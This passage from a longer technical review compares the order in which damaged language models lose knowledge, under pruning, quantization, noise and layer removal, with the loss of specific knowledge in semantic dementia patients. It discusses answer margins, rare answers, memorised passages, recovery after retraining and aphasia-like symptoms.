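Results from magnetic stimulation of healthy people are more mixed. Campanella, Fabbro and Urgesi (2013), in *Cognitive and Anatomical Underpinnings of the Conceptual Knowledge for Common Objects*, stimulated the left temporal pole of 19 people for 15 minutes and then had them match a word to one of two pictures. Participants became slower to choose between closely related objects, such as two kitchen tools, but not between more distant ones. The pattern reversed for famous faces, where they were slower when the two people had different occupations but not when they had the same one. Accuracy did not change reliably in either case. Only the object results fit the idea that disruption alone harms fine distinctions first.

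The brain may adapt even to a short disruption. In *Using a combination of fMRI and anterior temporal lobe rTMS*, Binney and Lambon Ralph (2015) found that magnetic stimulation of one temporal lobe suppressed activity there and increased it in the other. This shift in activity isn't new learning, but it could protect some kinds of knowledge more than others.

Healthy people in a hurry also do better with "animal" than with "bird", and they have nothing to relearn. Relearning is therefore more likely to strengthen the order than to create it. A language model retrained after pruning is like Jarvis and colleagues' retrained network, in that it may have lost and recovered any general knowledge it has. Testing a model right after the damage, before any retraining, rules out that possibility.

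## Eight language models under seven kinds of damage

Wang and Bagci tested language models straight after damaging them, so relearning cannot explain the order in which the models lost their abilities. The eight models have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters and come from five families (Qwen2.5 in four sizes, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Phi). Four of the seven kinds of damage were random: noise, zeroed weights, silenced units and missing layers. The other three were compression methods that developers use: pruning with Wanda, pruning with SparseGPT and quantization with GPTQ. The researchers used "specific" to mean rare, so they compared facts with common answers to facts with rare ones and did not vary taxonomic level.

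The researchers tested the models on sixteen tasks with 300 questions each. They generated six of the tasks: adding two, three or four two-digit numbers (three tasks), naming a country's capital, finding a three-digit code in a list of twelve, and copying a nonsense word. The other ten came from published tests of science, common sense, reading and academic subjects. Every question came in four formats. The model had to choose among candidate answers, write only the answer, write it inside JSON (a notation for structured data), or write it twice with a comma in between. The researchers increased each kind of damage in steps until the models had little ability left. They had written down their main predictions and pass marks in advance.

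### A formula for the decline

Wang and Bagci describe the loss with the formula

*c* = exp(−*nh*),

where *c* is the share of the original ability that remains after correction for guessing, *h* is the strength of the damage and *n* is the fragility of the task in a given format. At any one dose, *h* is the same for all tasks. If one task is twice as fragile as another, its remaining share is the square of the other's, so damage that leaves the first at 80% leaves the second at 64%.

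Under random damage, writing the bare answer was typically 1.5 times as fragile as choosing it, writing it in JSON 2.5 times and writing it twice about 8 times. The researchers also scored the answers leniently, giving credit whenever the right answer appeared anywhere in the output, and the factors fell to 1.45, 1.64 and 1.93. For damage that leaves choosing at 80%, the formula gives these results:

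| Format | Ability left, strict scoring | Ability left, lenient scoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose an answer | 80% | 80% |
| Write the bare answer | 72% | 72% |
| Write it in JSON | 57% | 69% |
| Write it twice | 17% | 65% |

Most of the apparent collapse in the last row therefore comes from models failing to follow the format rather than losing the facts. On the task of writing an answer twice, 83% of the errors at intermediate damage broke the required pattern, and 79% of those outputs still contained the right answer.

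The smaller gap between choosing and writing depends partly on assumptions about guessing. Wang and Bagci predicted that choosing an answer would be more robust than writing one in at least seven of the eight models, even assuming that guessing never earns a point on a written answer, but under that assumption it was more robust in only five.

### What the different kinds of damage have in common

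To compare two kinds of damage, the researchers worked out how early each task failed relative to the others under each kind, allowing for format, and correlated the results. Within a model, two kinds of random damage gave nearly the same order, with a median correlation of 0.90. The order under compression also agreed with the order under random damage in the same model, with a median of 0.875, even though what compression removes or how it rounds depends on the effect on sample text. Without four extreme tasks, this second correlation falls to 0.73, which is still far higher than chance would produce.

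The agreement may hold only for damage spread through the whole network. As a control, Wang and Bagci removed a block of consecutive layers near the end, but they could measure the result in only three models. The order agreed moderately with the order under noise in two of them (0.53 and 0.54) and not at all in the third (−0.04). *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) also reports that a damaged model's symptoms depend on the depth of the lesion.

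Agreement was much weaker for single questions. Within a task, the correlations between which questions survived one kind of random damage and which survived another were only 0.17 to 0.33. Two runs of the same kind of damage agreed about as poorly, so whether a particular answer survives a given run depends a good deal on chance.

### Answer margins

The tasks with the narrowest answer margins in the intact model failed first. The margin explained a median of 63% of the differences in fragility between tasks. In six of seven models, the intact model's accuracy predicted fragility less well than its margin did, so the tasks that failed first were not simply the hardest ones.

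Wang and Bagci offer a simple reason. Suppose the intact model prefers the right answer by a margin *m*, and damage shifts this preference by a random amount of typical size σ. The model stays correct as long as the shift does not wipe out the margin, so survival depends only on the ratio *m*/σ. This fits the formula for *c* at every dose only if fragility is a power of the task's typical margin μ:

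*n* ∝ μ^(−β).

The median estimate of β was 1.95. If β is 2, a task with twice the margin has a quarter of the fragility, so damage that leaves the task with the smaller margin at 40% leaves the other at about 80%. But the estimates for single models ranged from 0.74 to 3.07, so the exact value means little. On this account, damage can cause an error without erasing the correct answer, by making another answer score higher.

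How robust factual knowledge appears can depend on the test used to measure it. Capitals had one of the four widest margins in every model and were among the last tasks to fail. Questions on history, nutrition, geography and psychology from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects, had middling margins and were more fragile than the average task.

### Rare answers

Wang and Bagci tested the effect of rarity within two recall tasks, capitals and a set of science questions called SciQ. They kept only the questions the intact model had answered correctly, and measured how often each answer stayed correct across all the damaged versions of the model. To measure rarity, they counted how often each country and its capital appear together in the Dolma text collection and, for SciQ, how often the answer appears.

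Common answers survived longer in all eight models and under each of the seven kinds of damage, with median correlations of 0.42 for capitals and 0.38 for SciQ. The figure for capitals is probably too low, because the search index wrongly returned a count of zero for Italy with Rome and for Bulgaria with Sofia. Correcting the counts raises it to 0.48. Frequency hardly mattered for the three-digit codes (0.08), which the model could read in the prompt instead of having to remember.

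All the answers in the capitals task are names of cities, so a difference in taxonomic level cannot explain the result, just as it could not for the lion and panther pairs in the patient battery. The task also separates the effect of rare words from that of unfamiliar subjects, which the patients' naming tests could not do. The frequency of the capital's name predicted survival even when the researchers held the country's frequency constant (0.48 to 0.70), but the country's frequency had no consistent effect when they held the capital's constant (−0.22 to 0.18). In these models, then, survival depended on the rarity of the answer rather than the rarity of the subject. But even a little-known country appears in a great many texts, so the range of subject rarity was narrow, and the test is not much of a guide to questions about truly obscure people or books.

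The evidence that rare answers fail first because of their narrow margins is mixed. An item's margin predicted its survival fairly well when models chose among candidates (0.55 to 0.66), but much less well when they wrote the answer (0.04 to 0.27). For written answers, frequency still mattered with the margin held constant. The margin compares the right answer only with the few wrong ones on the list, whereas a model that writes its answer could produce any word. Matching "robin" and "animal" on their margins would therefore be a better control in a multiple-choice test than in a naming test.

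Rarity also had the smallest effect of the three influences. Averaged over all the damage, the rarest quarter of answers lost 17 percentage points more ability than the most common quarter. Narrow-margin and wide-margin tasks differed by 33 points, and writing an answer twice differed from choosing it by 42 points.

### Errors that drift toward the familiar

Like JL, who fell back on familiar animals, damaged language models moved toward common answers. When a model named the wrong capital from the set, that capital was more common than the right one in 62–100% of cases, depending on the model. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if damage removes rare capitals first, even a capital picked at random would usually be more common than the one it replaced.

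The multiple-choice errors are more convincing. Each question had three wrong options, so an unbiased model would pick the most common of them in a third of its errors. The damaged models picked it in 48–62% of their errors. *DB-LLM* (2024) reports a similar bias in a model with very few bits per weight, which was about 1.6 times as likely to predict a frequent token as a rare one.

These models seldom failed to answer, unlike the patients and the small hub network. Their wrong answers were fluent, and their confidence fell more slowly than their accuracy. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured confidence on questions that a model had answered correctly before compression and wrongly afterwards. For a Llama model with 4-bit weights, the median confidence in the new, wrong answers was 0.50 to 0.60. A language model has no threshold that it must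 reach before it gives a name, so it does not show the omissions that are the main error in late semantic dementia.

### Predictions that failed

Wang and Bagci list four failed predictions as limits on their claims. One concerned the comparison of choosing with writing, and another was that each compression method would produce the same order in different models. This held for Wanda (0.92) and SparseGPT (0.93) but not for GPTQ, where the median correlation between models was 0.095. Noise may be part of the reason, since most models had only four usable settings of GPTQ and eight of each pruning method. But each model's order under GPTQ still correlated with its own order under random damage, at 0.53 to 0.90, so noise probably doesn't explain all of the difference.

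The third failed prediction concerned longer answers. In four models, the researchers compared noise with Wanda pruning on mathematics problems with written steps, computer code, detailed instructions and function calls. They had predicted that at least 75% of the 16 combinations of task and model would keep roughly the same rank under both kinds of damage, but only ten (62.5%) did. The mathematics problems became more fragile under pruning in three of the four models.

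The fourth was a prediction of accuracy. The researchers took each task's fragility from random damage, estimated the strength of a compression method from four tasks, and predicted the scores on the other twelve. The median error was 11 to 12 percentage points, which missed their target of 10. The method was still useful, because assuming that every task loses the same share of ability gives an error of 20 to 21 points. It could hardly have done much better, since two runs of the same random damage at the same dose differed by almost 12 points. Fragilities taken from other model families worked nearly as well as the model's own.

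The largest model had 32 billion parameters, and it is unclear how far the results extend beyond that size. Within the Qwen family, the agreement between random kinds of damage was 0.96 at 1.5 billion parameters, 0.91 at 7 billion, 0.76 at 14 billion and 0.84 at 32 billion. Size can also change how well a network compensates for damage. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied the attention components that fetch a name from earlier in the prompt, which is a different task from remembering facts. They removed the same amount of support for the right name from models of different sizes. In a model with 410 million parameters, the rest of the network made up for the whole loss, but in one with 12 billion, about three quarters of the loss remained.

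### Popular and obscure subjects

Wu and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about rarity. They applied 11 compression methods at various strengths to three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, and asked the models roughly 14,000 questions from PopQA, which covers people, books and other things. They sorted the questions into three equal groups by how often people visit the subject's Wikipedia page. The compressed models answered more questions correctly about popular subjects than about obscure ones, but the obscure group kept a larger share of its original accuracy in 104 of 105 combinations of model and compression setting.

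Wang and Bagci give two reasons for the disagreement. Wu and colleagues measured the subject's popularity, which had no effect of its own in the capitals task. They also compared accuracy before and after compression without checking whether the intact model had learned the answers. A model may get an obscure athlete's sport right only because "football" is its default answer, and damage is unlikely to change that default.

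Another analysis in the same paper counters the second objection. Wu and colleagues took the questions that the intact model had answered correctly and counted how many it got wrong after compression. On PopQA, the loss was greater for popular subjects than for obscure ones in 93 of 105 combinations. For example, a Llama model with 5% of its layers removed lost 19% of its correct answers about obscure subjects and 38–40% of those about subjects in the other two groups.

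Keeping only correct answers does not remove lucky ones, however. Suppose a model gives 20 correct answers about obscure subjects and 80 about popular ones, and 10 in each group are default answers that happen to be right. If damage destroys half of the real knowledge in each group and leaves the defaults alone, the model loses 5 of the 20 obscure answers (25%) and 35 of the 80 popular ones (44%). The popular group loses a larger share of its correct answers even though both groups lost the same share of real knowledge. Whether this happened in PopQA is unknown, because Wang and Bagci did not test that data. Sorting the PopQA answers by their own frequency, within each type of question, would help to settle it.

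The pattern was also weaker in a second set of questions, Head-to-Tail. Among questions that the intact models had answered correctly, the loss was greater for popular subjects in only 48 of 105 combinations. The results of Wu and colleagues therefore count against the idea that compression always removes knowledge of obscure subjects first, but they do not establish that it removes knowledge of popular subjects first.

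Damage to one part of a model does reduce accuracy more on obscure subjects than on popular ones. Some recent models store much of their factual knowledge in large tables, which they search using short sequences of words from the text. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, reduced the tables of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to about one bit per value. Accuracy on PopQA fell by 6.24 percentage points for the least popular quarter of subjects and by 1.51 for the most popular. When asked who wrote *The Pianoplayers*, the original model correctly answered Anthony Burgess, but the damaged one answered Ellen Gilchrist.

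They traced the loss to a "gate", a number that scales how much the table contributes at each word. In one layer the gate was 0.035 at the word "The" but between 0.20 and 0.26 on the pieces of "Pianoplayers", so errors in the table did the most harm at the rare name. *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026) also quantized such tables in a Qwen model and considered only PopQA questions that the intact model had answered correctly. Again, errors were less common for more popular subjects.

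What the damage affects could explain the difference from the capitals task. A lookup table finds its entry through the words of the question, so the rarity of the subject matters. When damage is spread through the whole network, the model must still pick the answer over others, and common answers have an advantage. Wang and Bagci's finding about countries and capitals therefore need not hold for damage to a single component.

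Rarity had no clear effect in an older kind of language model that sorts texts into categories. In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2025) trained 30 copies of each pruned and unpruned classifier and looked for texts on which the two groups disagreed. In the datasets with many topics, the most common topics had no such texts, and the other topics had them roughly in proportion to their size. The affected texts tended to be longer and harder to read. The classifiers received the whole text as input, so the result is more about rare categories than about memory of rare facts.

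### Does compression harm facts or reasoning first?

Studies also disagree about which broad kinds of ability compression harms more. *Compressing LLMs* (2023) introduced tests of compressed models with and without the necessary facts in the prompt. Wang and Bagci cite it as evidence that pruning harms the recall of facts before the use of information in the prompt. In *UniComp* (2026), however, von Rad, Cao and Geiger concluded from more than 40 data sets that compression largely preserves factual knowledge but harms reasoning. They reported that Llama-3.1-8B kept 84% of its knowledge score and 40% of its reasoning score after they pruned half its weights with Wanda.

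The knowledge tests were multiple choice, while two of the three reasoning tests required a written solution. The published scores allow a correction for guessing, assuming four options and a chance score of 25% on the multiple-choice tests:

| Test | Format | Score before | Score after | Share kept, raw | Share kept, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | Choice | 61.4 | 40.6 | 66% | 43% |
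| ARC-Challenge (school science) | Choice | 53.5 | 45.0 | 84% | 70% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | Choice | 79.1 | 68.2 | 86% | 80% |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | Choice | 33.3 | 23.3 | 70% | None |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Written | 76.8 | 19.5 | 25% | 25% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | Written | 30.2 | 7.6 | 25% | 25% |

The correction shrinks the gap between MMLU and GSM8K from 41 points to about 17. Part of the remaining gap may arise because models choose answers on MMLU but write them on GSM8K. Wang and Bagci found that, under compression, writing was typically 1.4 times as fragile as choosing, which would lower the 43% for MMLU to about 31%. The scores for ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag would stay well above those for mathematics, but HellaSwag tests common sense more than facts. MMLU covers the most academic facts of the three knowledge tests in the table, and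 its score fell the most.

Guessing cannot explain all of the opposing evidence. When von Rad and colleagues quantized the same model to 4 bits with GPTQ, its MMLU score did not change, but its MATH-500 score fell by a third. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) kept the format constant by comparing easier and harder problems from the same mathematics test. Quantization hardly affected the two easiest levels but harmed the three harder ones much more. Wang and Bagci found that every extra number in an addition made the task more fragile.

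Multi-step reasoning is fragile because one mistake can make the final answer wrong. If a damaged model has a 97% chance of getting each step right, it solves a two-step problem 94% of the time and a twenty-step problem only 54% of the time. Reasoning can therefore fail before factual recall even if damage harms each step no more than it harms the recall of a fact.

Wang and Bagci argue that correcting for chance and comparing tasks within one format resolve most published disagreements. Their audit of 20 studies did not include *UniComp*, *Compressing LLMs* or the work of Wu and colleagues, and their test of longer answers failed. The dispute over reasoning is therefore only partly resolved.

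The sample text used to guide pruning also affects which abilities a model loses. When von Rad and colleagues replaced general web text with science and mathematics problems, the pruned Llama model's score on GSM8K rose from 36.9% to 55%, while its performance on the knowledge tests held up. Wang and Bagci argue that what a model loses first is determined before the damage, but they used the same general web text for all three compression methods, so they could not have seen this effect.

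### Facts under mild quantization

The damage in Wang and Bagci's study often went far beyond what a developer would accept. At ordinary levels of quantization, models lose few facts. In *Through a Compressed Lens*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) stored each weight of three models in 4 or 8 bits and asked the models to complete facts such as who someone's father is. With 8 bits, recall was about as good as in the original models. With 4 bits, it fell, and it fell more in the smaller of two Qwen models. The losses were greatest for kinds of facts that the intact model had not fully learned, which fits the idea that the least secure knowledge is lost first.

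Damage notably impaired the models' recall of people's fathers, people's mothers, the positions athletes play, and the continents where landmarks stand. Parents' names are often rare, but continent names are common, so a common answer did not guarantee that the models would retain a fact. Within each kind of fact, though, models may still retain common answers longer than rare ones.

Wang and colleagues also asked questions that join two facts, such as where a novel's author was born. The model must first identify the author, whom the question does not name, and then give the birthplace. Quantization reduced performance on the first step by up to 30%, but on the second by only about 4% on average. It sometimes improved recall slightly. The researchers suggest that rounding may act as helpful noise, but they did not test this explanation.

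### Rarity is not taxonomic level

None of these experiments tests whether a damaged language model loses "robin" before "bird" and "bird" before "animal". No published study appears to have damaged a language model and tested its subordinate, basic and superordinate knowledge of the same items. The closest work is by Jarvis and colleagues, whose small linear network learned a table of features rather than language.

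Wang and Bagci's results give no reason to expect taxonomic level to matter once frequency and competition are equal. Researchers could test this with pairs in which the specific word is more common, such as "dog" and "mammal", since "dog" is far more common in everyday text. They could show a damaged model a description of a dog and ask it to pick the right word from a list, once with "dog" among the names of other animals and once with "mammal" among the names of other classes. If the model loses "mammal" first even when the two questions have equal margins, frequency matters more than level. If it loses "dog" first, as a patient with severe semantic dementia might, level has an effect that rarity cannot explain.

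## Pruned models that lose exact answers and memorised passages

"Specific" knowledge here means exact knowledge, such as a year rather than a century, or the wording of a passage rather than its gist. When a pruned language model stops giving an exact answer, it may have lost the answer, or it may still have it but rank another higher. Hints and repeated attempts can help distinguish these cases, as they do in patients. Wen and colleagues ran comparable checks on Qwen3-8B before and after removing half of its weights with the pruning method Wanda.

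### The Azores example

After pruning, the model's date for the discovery of the Azores changed from "Around 1427" to "the 15th century", a less specific answer, as when JL called a swan a bird. However, the pruned model still picked the right answer from four options, and the first token of that answer still ranked third among all possible next tokens.

One example does not show that pruned models generally give vaguer answers. Wen and colleagues used it to illustrate a near miss and did not count how many of the wrong answers were vaguer versions of the right ones. The rank is also weak evidence about the year, because the first token of "Around 1427" is probably just "Around", which could begin many dates.

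*What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026) comes closer to testing exactness. It examined pruned models that turn a person's request into a command for household devices. The models kept choosing the right operation, the general part of the command, for longer than the right device and value. However, a home usually has more devices and possible values than operations, so these details are harder to guess.

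### Recognised but no longer produced

Wen and colleagues used 200 questions in each of nine languages and tracked those that the model, before pruning, answered correctly both in writing and as four-option multiple choice. Using several languages gave them more failures to study, because the same pruning lowered written accuracy by 1.1 percentage points in English but by 21.3 in Swahili.

After pruning, the model could still choose the right answer but could no longer write it for 12% of these questions in English, 35% in Arabic, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. It seldom failed at both choosing and writing. When it could choose the right answer but not write it, the first token of that answer had a median rank of 3.5 in a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. The median rank was 17 for questions that the intact model had failed.

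The model wrote its answers by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so a token ranked third never appears. Wen and colleagues therefore also sampled ten answers at random for each question, favouring more probable tokens, and checked whether any of the ten was right. Pruning lowered accuracy under greedy decoding by 9.1 points, from 46.9% to 37.8%. It lowered the share of questions with at least one right answer among the ten samples by only 0.7 points, from 57.0% to 56.3%.

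That second figure is an upper limit on what a user could get, because the user would not know which of the ten answers to believe. It also hardly registers large losses. If a single sample is right with probability *p*, the chance of at least one right answer in ten independent samples is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰.

When *p* falls from 60% to 25%, this chance falls only from nearly 100% to 94%. The result shows that pruning seldom eliminated a right answer, but it may have made the answer much less probable.

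The pattern is similar for computer code. Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-Compression*, found that pruning reduced a model's chance of writing a working program on the first attempt more than its chance of writing one at least once in 100 attempts. The same caution applies more strongly here, because a model can lose even more of its ability and still succeed once in 100 attempts.

Wen and colleagues also gave the model one worked example before each question. This cut the accuracy gap between the intact and pruned models from 23.5 to 5.5 points in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic. A small hint brought many answers back, much as hearing the first sound of a word can help a stroke patient say it. But the example may simply have shown the model what form its answers should take.

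Bengali fits the idea of demotion less well. The model could choose but not write a high share of the Bengali answers, yet sampling ten times produced a correct answer for only 12% of the Bengali questions that the pruned model failed under greedy decoding, compared with 59% in Swahili. The intact model could not answer some of these questions either.

### When the answer is already in the prompt

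The experiment's most important limit is that every prompt included a passage to answer from, so the model could find the date in the text and did not need to remember it. The wrong options were answers to other questions, and most of them probably did not appear in the passage, so the model could have picked the right option because it had just read it. Wen and colleagues also tried wrong options that shared many letter sequences with the right answer. This hardly changed the results, but these options also came from other questions.

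Pruning harms a model's recall of facts from training sooner than its use of information in the prompt. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) found that shrinking a model by more than 30% significantly reduced its recall of such facts, while shrinking it by 60–70% left its use of information in the prompt largely intact. A test that supplies the relevant passage may therefore understate how much pruning harms recall of facts stored in the weights.

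*Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?* (2023) examined whether compression makes a model forget knowledge or only "displaces" it. It favoured displacement, because adding suitable prompts was an efficient way to recover performance. However, the prompts may improve how the model handles the task in general, so the better scores are weaker evidence for displacement than they seem.

Some pruned models became worse at choosing the right answer as well as at writing it. Among Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models clearly kept choosing right answers that they could no longer write. In the smaller models, choosing declined at least as much as writing, even when the prompt included the passage and the options. Wen and colleagues suggest that larger models store information more redundantly. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because Phi-3-mini,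 which is smaller than the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, could still choose about half of the answers but could no longer write them.

### Passages learned word for word

Memorised passages are the most exact knowledge a language model holds. Researchers test for them by giving the model the beginning of a passage from its training text and checking whether it continues the passage word for word.

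In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) tried to suppress such recitation by removing attention heads, the components within each layer that work in parallel and draw information from different earlier positions in the text. They gave every head an on-off switch and trained the switches to turn off as many heads as possible without making the model worse at predicting WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. As a control, they removed the same number of heads at random and averaged the results over five random choices.

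The table shows the models' perplexity on WikiText and how many passages they recited when prompted with 32 tokens and tested on the next 32.

| | GPT-2-XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads removed | 729 of 1,200 | 396 of 1,024 | 374 of 1,024 |
| Passages recited, intact | 5,540 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Passages recited, chosen heads removed | 473 | 2,875 | 3,500 |
| Passages recited, random heads removed | 330 | 4,326 | 4,751 |
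| Perplexity, intact | 10.08 | 7.56 | 6.90 |
| Perplexity, chosen heads removed | 9.16 | 7.32 | 6.73 |
| Perplexity, random heads removed | 146.82 | 18.30 | 17.20 |

Removing random heads suppressed recitation about as well as removing chosen ones. Choosing the heads carefully added good performance on WikiText, which the researchers had selected for. They measured that performance on different text from the same collection, which guards against memorising the test but not against favouring Wikipedia articles. If they had trained the switches to preserve the memorised passages instead, the models might have kept those and become worse at WikiText. The experiment therefore shows that a model can lose most of its recitation and still predict WikiText well, but not that damage naturally destroys exact passages first.

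A second version preserved performance on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. It removed fewer heads and suppressed recitation less. For GPT-2-XL, the published counts for random removal are identical in both versions, even though the number of heads removed differs. This looks like a copying error, so the Pythia figures are safer to rely on.

Pruning narrowed the margins on memorised passages far more than on other text. In the intact Pythia-2.8B, the average gap in log-probability between the two most probable next tokens was 8.79 on memorised passages and 2.01 on other text. After pruning, the gaps were 3.60 and 1.86. Wang and Bagci's finding that tasks with wide margins survive longest would suggest that the memorised passages were safe, given their wide margins before pruning.

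Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro suggest that many heads normally attend to the same earlier word in a memorised passage, and that removing some of them weakens this joint signal. But they averaged the gap over everything the model wrote. Once a pruned model makes a mistake and leaves the passage, it writes ordinary text, for which a narrow gap is normal. The failure may therefore have caused part of the drop, rather than resulted from it.

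### Fragile passages or long ones?

*Bits and Memories* (Sasi, 2026) avoids the problem of selection by quantizing models without regard to any task. After quantization to 4-bit weights, a Pythia model with one billion parameters still reproduced 72% of the passages it had memorised, and its perplexity rose by 4%. A model with 410 million parameters reproduced only 27%, and its perplexity rose by 73%. The smaller model's average run of correct tokens before the first error fell from about 28 out of 32 to about 12.

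Sasi concludes that quantization removes memorised text faster than general ability. The measure behind this conclusion is

*s* = ln *m* / ln *c*,

where *m* is the share of passages the model can still recite and *c* is its old perplexity divided by its new one. Values above 1 mean that memorised text suffers more, and *s* was about 8 for the largest model. But *m* depends on getting 32 tokens right in a row, while perplexity measures the average error per token. As in multi-step reasoning, small chances of error add up over the passage. Dividing *s* by 32 gives a rough comparison per token, and the result for the largest model is then 0.25. On this basis, each memorised token is sturdier than ordinary text, and the passage is fragile mainly because a single error spoils it.

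Removing a model's smallest weights also reduces how much training text it can recite. Gupta, Waghela and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia models in *Pruning as a Defense*. In the largest, with 12 billion parameters, the share of sampled training passages that the model could recite fell from 2.2% to 1.4%, while perplexity rose from 7.42 to 8.20. Pruning only the attention layers lowered the share further, to 0.8%, but raised perplexity to 10.79. These figures are approximate because the detailed tables contain inconsistencies, including different starting values for the same unpruned model.

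Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, compared several kinds of knowledge in one damaged model. They split some of the weight matrices of OLMo-2 7B into components and estimated how much a small change to each would increase the model's error, averaged over a large sample of text. A component that many texts rely on scores high. One that serves only a few passages may be essential for those, but it scores low on average. The researchers removed the low-scoring components from three layers, which raised perplexity by 20%. The model kept these shares of its original accuracy:

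| Ability | Share kept |
| --- | --- |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts without a text | 74–86% |
| Finding facts in a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

In factual recall, accuracy hardly fell for common relations such as a country's largest city, but it fell by 78% for companies' chief executives. In one mathematics problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

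This is the clearest evidence in a language model that exact and rarely used knowledge can disappear while general abilities survive. But the method removes narrowly used components by design, so we cannot infer from this result what random damage would do. Merullo and colleagues also used memorised passages to decide which layers to edit, which partly explains why recitation suffered so much. That choice does not explain why the model was worse at recalling facts than at finding them in a text.

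### What comes back first after retraining

Developers often retrain a pruned model to repair some of the damage. When Jarvis and colleagues retrained a damaged linear network, it recovered general features much better than specific ones. No published study appears to have made the same comparison in a pruned language model, for example by checking whether "animal" returns before "robin". The available studies compare broader abilities.

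In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed whole layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters and retrained the pruned models on text the unpruned ones had written. The table shows each model's score as a share of its original score on function calling (writing a correct request to another program) and on school mathematics.

| Model | Function calling: pruned | After 1 million tokens | After 4.48 million | Mathematics: pruned | After 1 million tokens | After 4.48 million |
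| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 88% | 90% | 7% | 38% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 54% | 62% | 0% | 21% | 29% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 5% | 93% | 77% | 6% | 15% | 34% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 4% | 97% | 98% | 2% | 21% | 37% |

Mathematics and function calling had both almost vanished, but function calling returned far sooner. Function calling also requires exact names and values, but the prompt supplies most of them, so a model that has regained the right format can copy them, whereas it has to work out the answer to a mathematics problem. A lack of relevant practice does not explain the slower recovery in mathematics, because the training text included problems from the same collection as the test.

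Some of the early recovery may therefore be in the ability to respond properly. In *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026) found that pruning 30% of a Llama model lowered its instruction-following score from 0.74 to 0.41, while its scores on knowledge tests declined more gradually. Retraining on general instructions helped slightly more than retraining on mathematics problems, even when the test was mathematics. But the average gains were only about one percentage point, so they explain little of the total loss.

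Pruning impairs exact calculation even when the format is trivial. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) gave models problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, whose answers are single digits. Removing a quarter of the layers lowered average accuracy across three model families from 72.5% to 29%, and retraining raised it to 51.1%. If guessing would score 10%, the models kept 30% of their above-chance accuracy after pruning and had 66% of it after retraining. Another model, with half its layers removed, still had trouble with this arithmetic after nearly 100 billion tokens of retraining.

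A deliberately removed concept can return much faster. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) describes deleting the neurons in small language models that were most important for recognising a concept, such as place names. After two passes of retraining, one model's average score was within 0.022 of its original value on a scale from 0 to 1. The concept had moved to other neurons in earlier layers.

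A pruned model that recovers a fact after retraining may have learned it again from the new text, so recovery alone does not show that the fact survived pruning. Researchers could test this by retraining the model on text that contains none of the tested facts. If the model could then give an exact date that it had lost after pruning, the remaining weights must have held some trace of it.

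## Damage confined to one component of a language model

Wang and Bagci found that models lose their abilities in a similar order under many kinds of damage, but nearly all of that damage was spread through the whole network. Damage to a single part might be more selective, just as some people with brain damage lose their knowledge of animals but not of tools. Here, an ability is "specific" if it covers one subject, such as animals, or one function of language, such as grammar.

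Damage within a layer can affect the attention heads or the feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single large feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. OLMoE, for example, has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers and uses eight per layer for each token.

### Scoring damaged models on an aphasia test

Aphasia is a language disorder caused by brain damage, most often a stroke. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues damaged five models of about one billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. They set 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the weights to zero in one weight matrix of one layer at a time. The damaged models then responded to 20 prompts from the Text Aphasia Battery, a test made up of short descriptions, repetition and simple questions. The researchers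 used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check the answers for 21 symptoms.

At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of answers after feed-forward damage and 56.8% after attention damage. The mix of symptoms also differed by 3.73 percentage points on a measure that combines all 21 symptoms, about as much as it changed from one level of severity to the next. Answers with unclear meaning were 2.7 points more common after feed-forward damage. Formulaic, off-topic, and short and simplified answers were also more common, but these differences were about one point each and were not statistically reliable after a correction for testing many symptoms.

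Damage to attention weights and damage to feed-forward weights produce different symptoms on average, but the symptoms of a single lesion are a poor guide to which type of weights was damaged. A classifier given one lesion's symptoms, in a model it had not seen before, identified the type correctly about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It is also unclear how far the difference extends to larger models. In a model with seven billion parameters, damage to a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, and the difference reappeared only when Roll and colleagues damaged several layers at once.

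### Vague words and lost concepts

One model with feed-forward damage, asked to describe a scene in which a boy pushes a girl, wrote "She has a thing. The boy has a thing." This is not evidence that the model had lost a concept, although a patient who had lost the names of objects might say something similar. The prompt did not mention any object, and the intact model had invented "a small, blue toy", so the damage made an invented detail vaguer.

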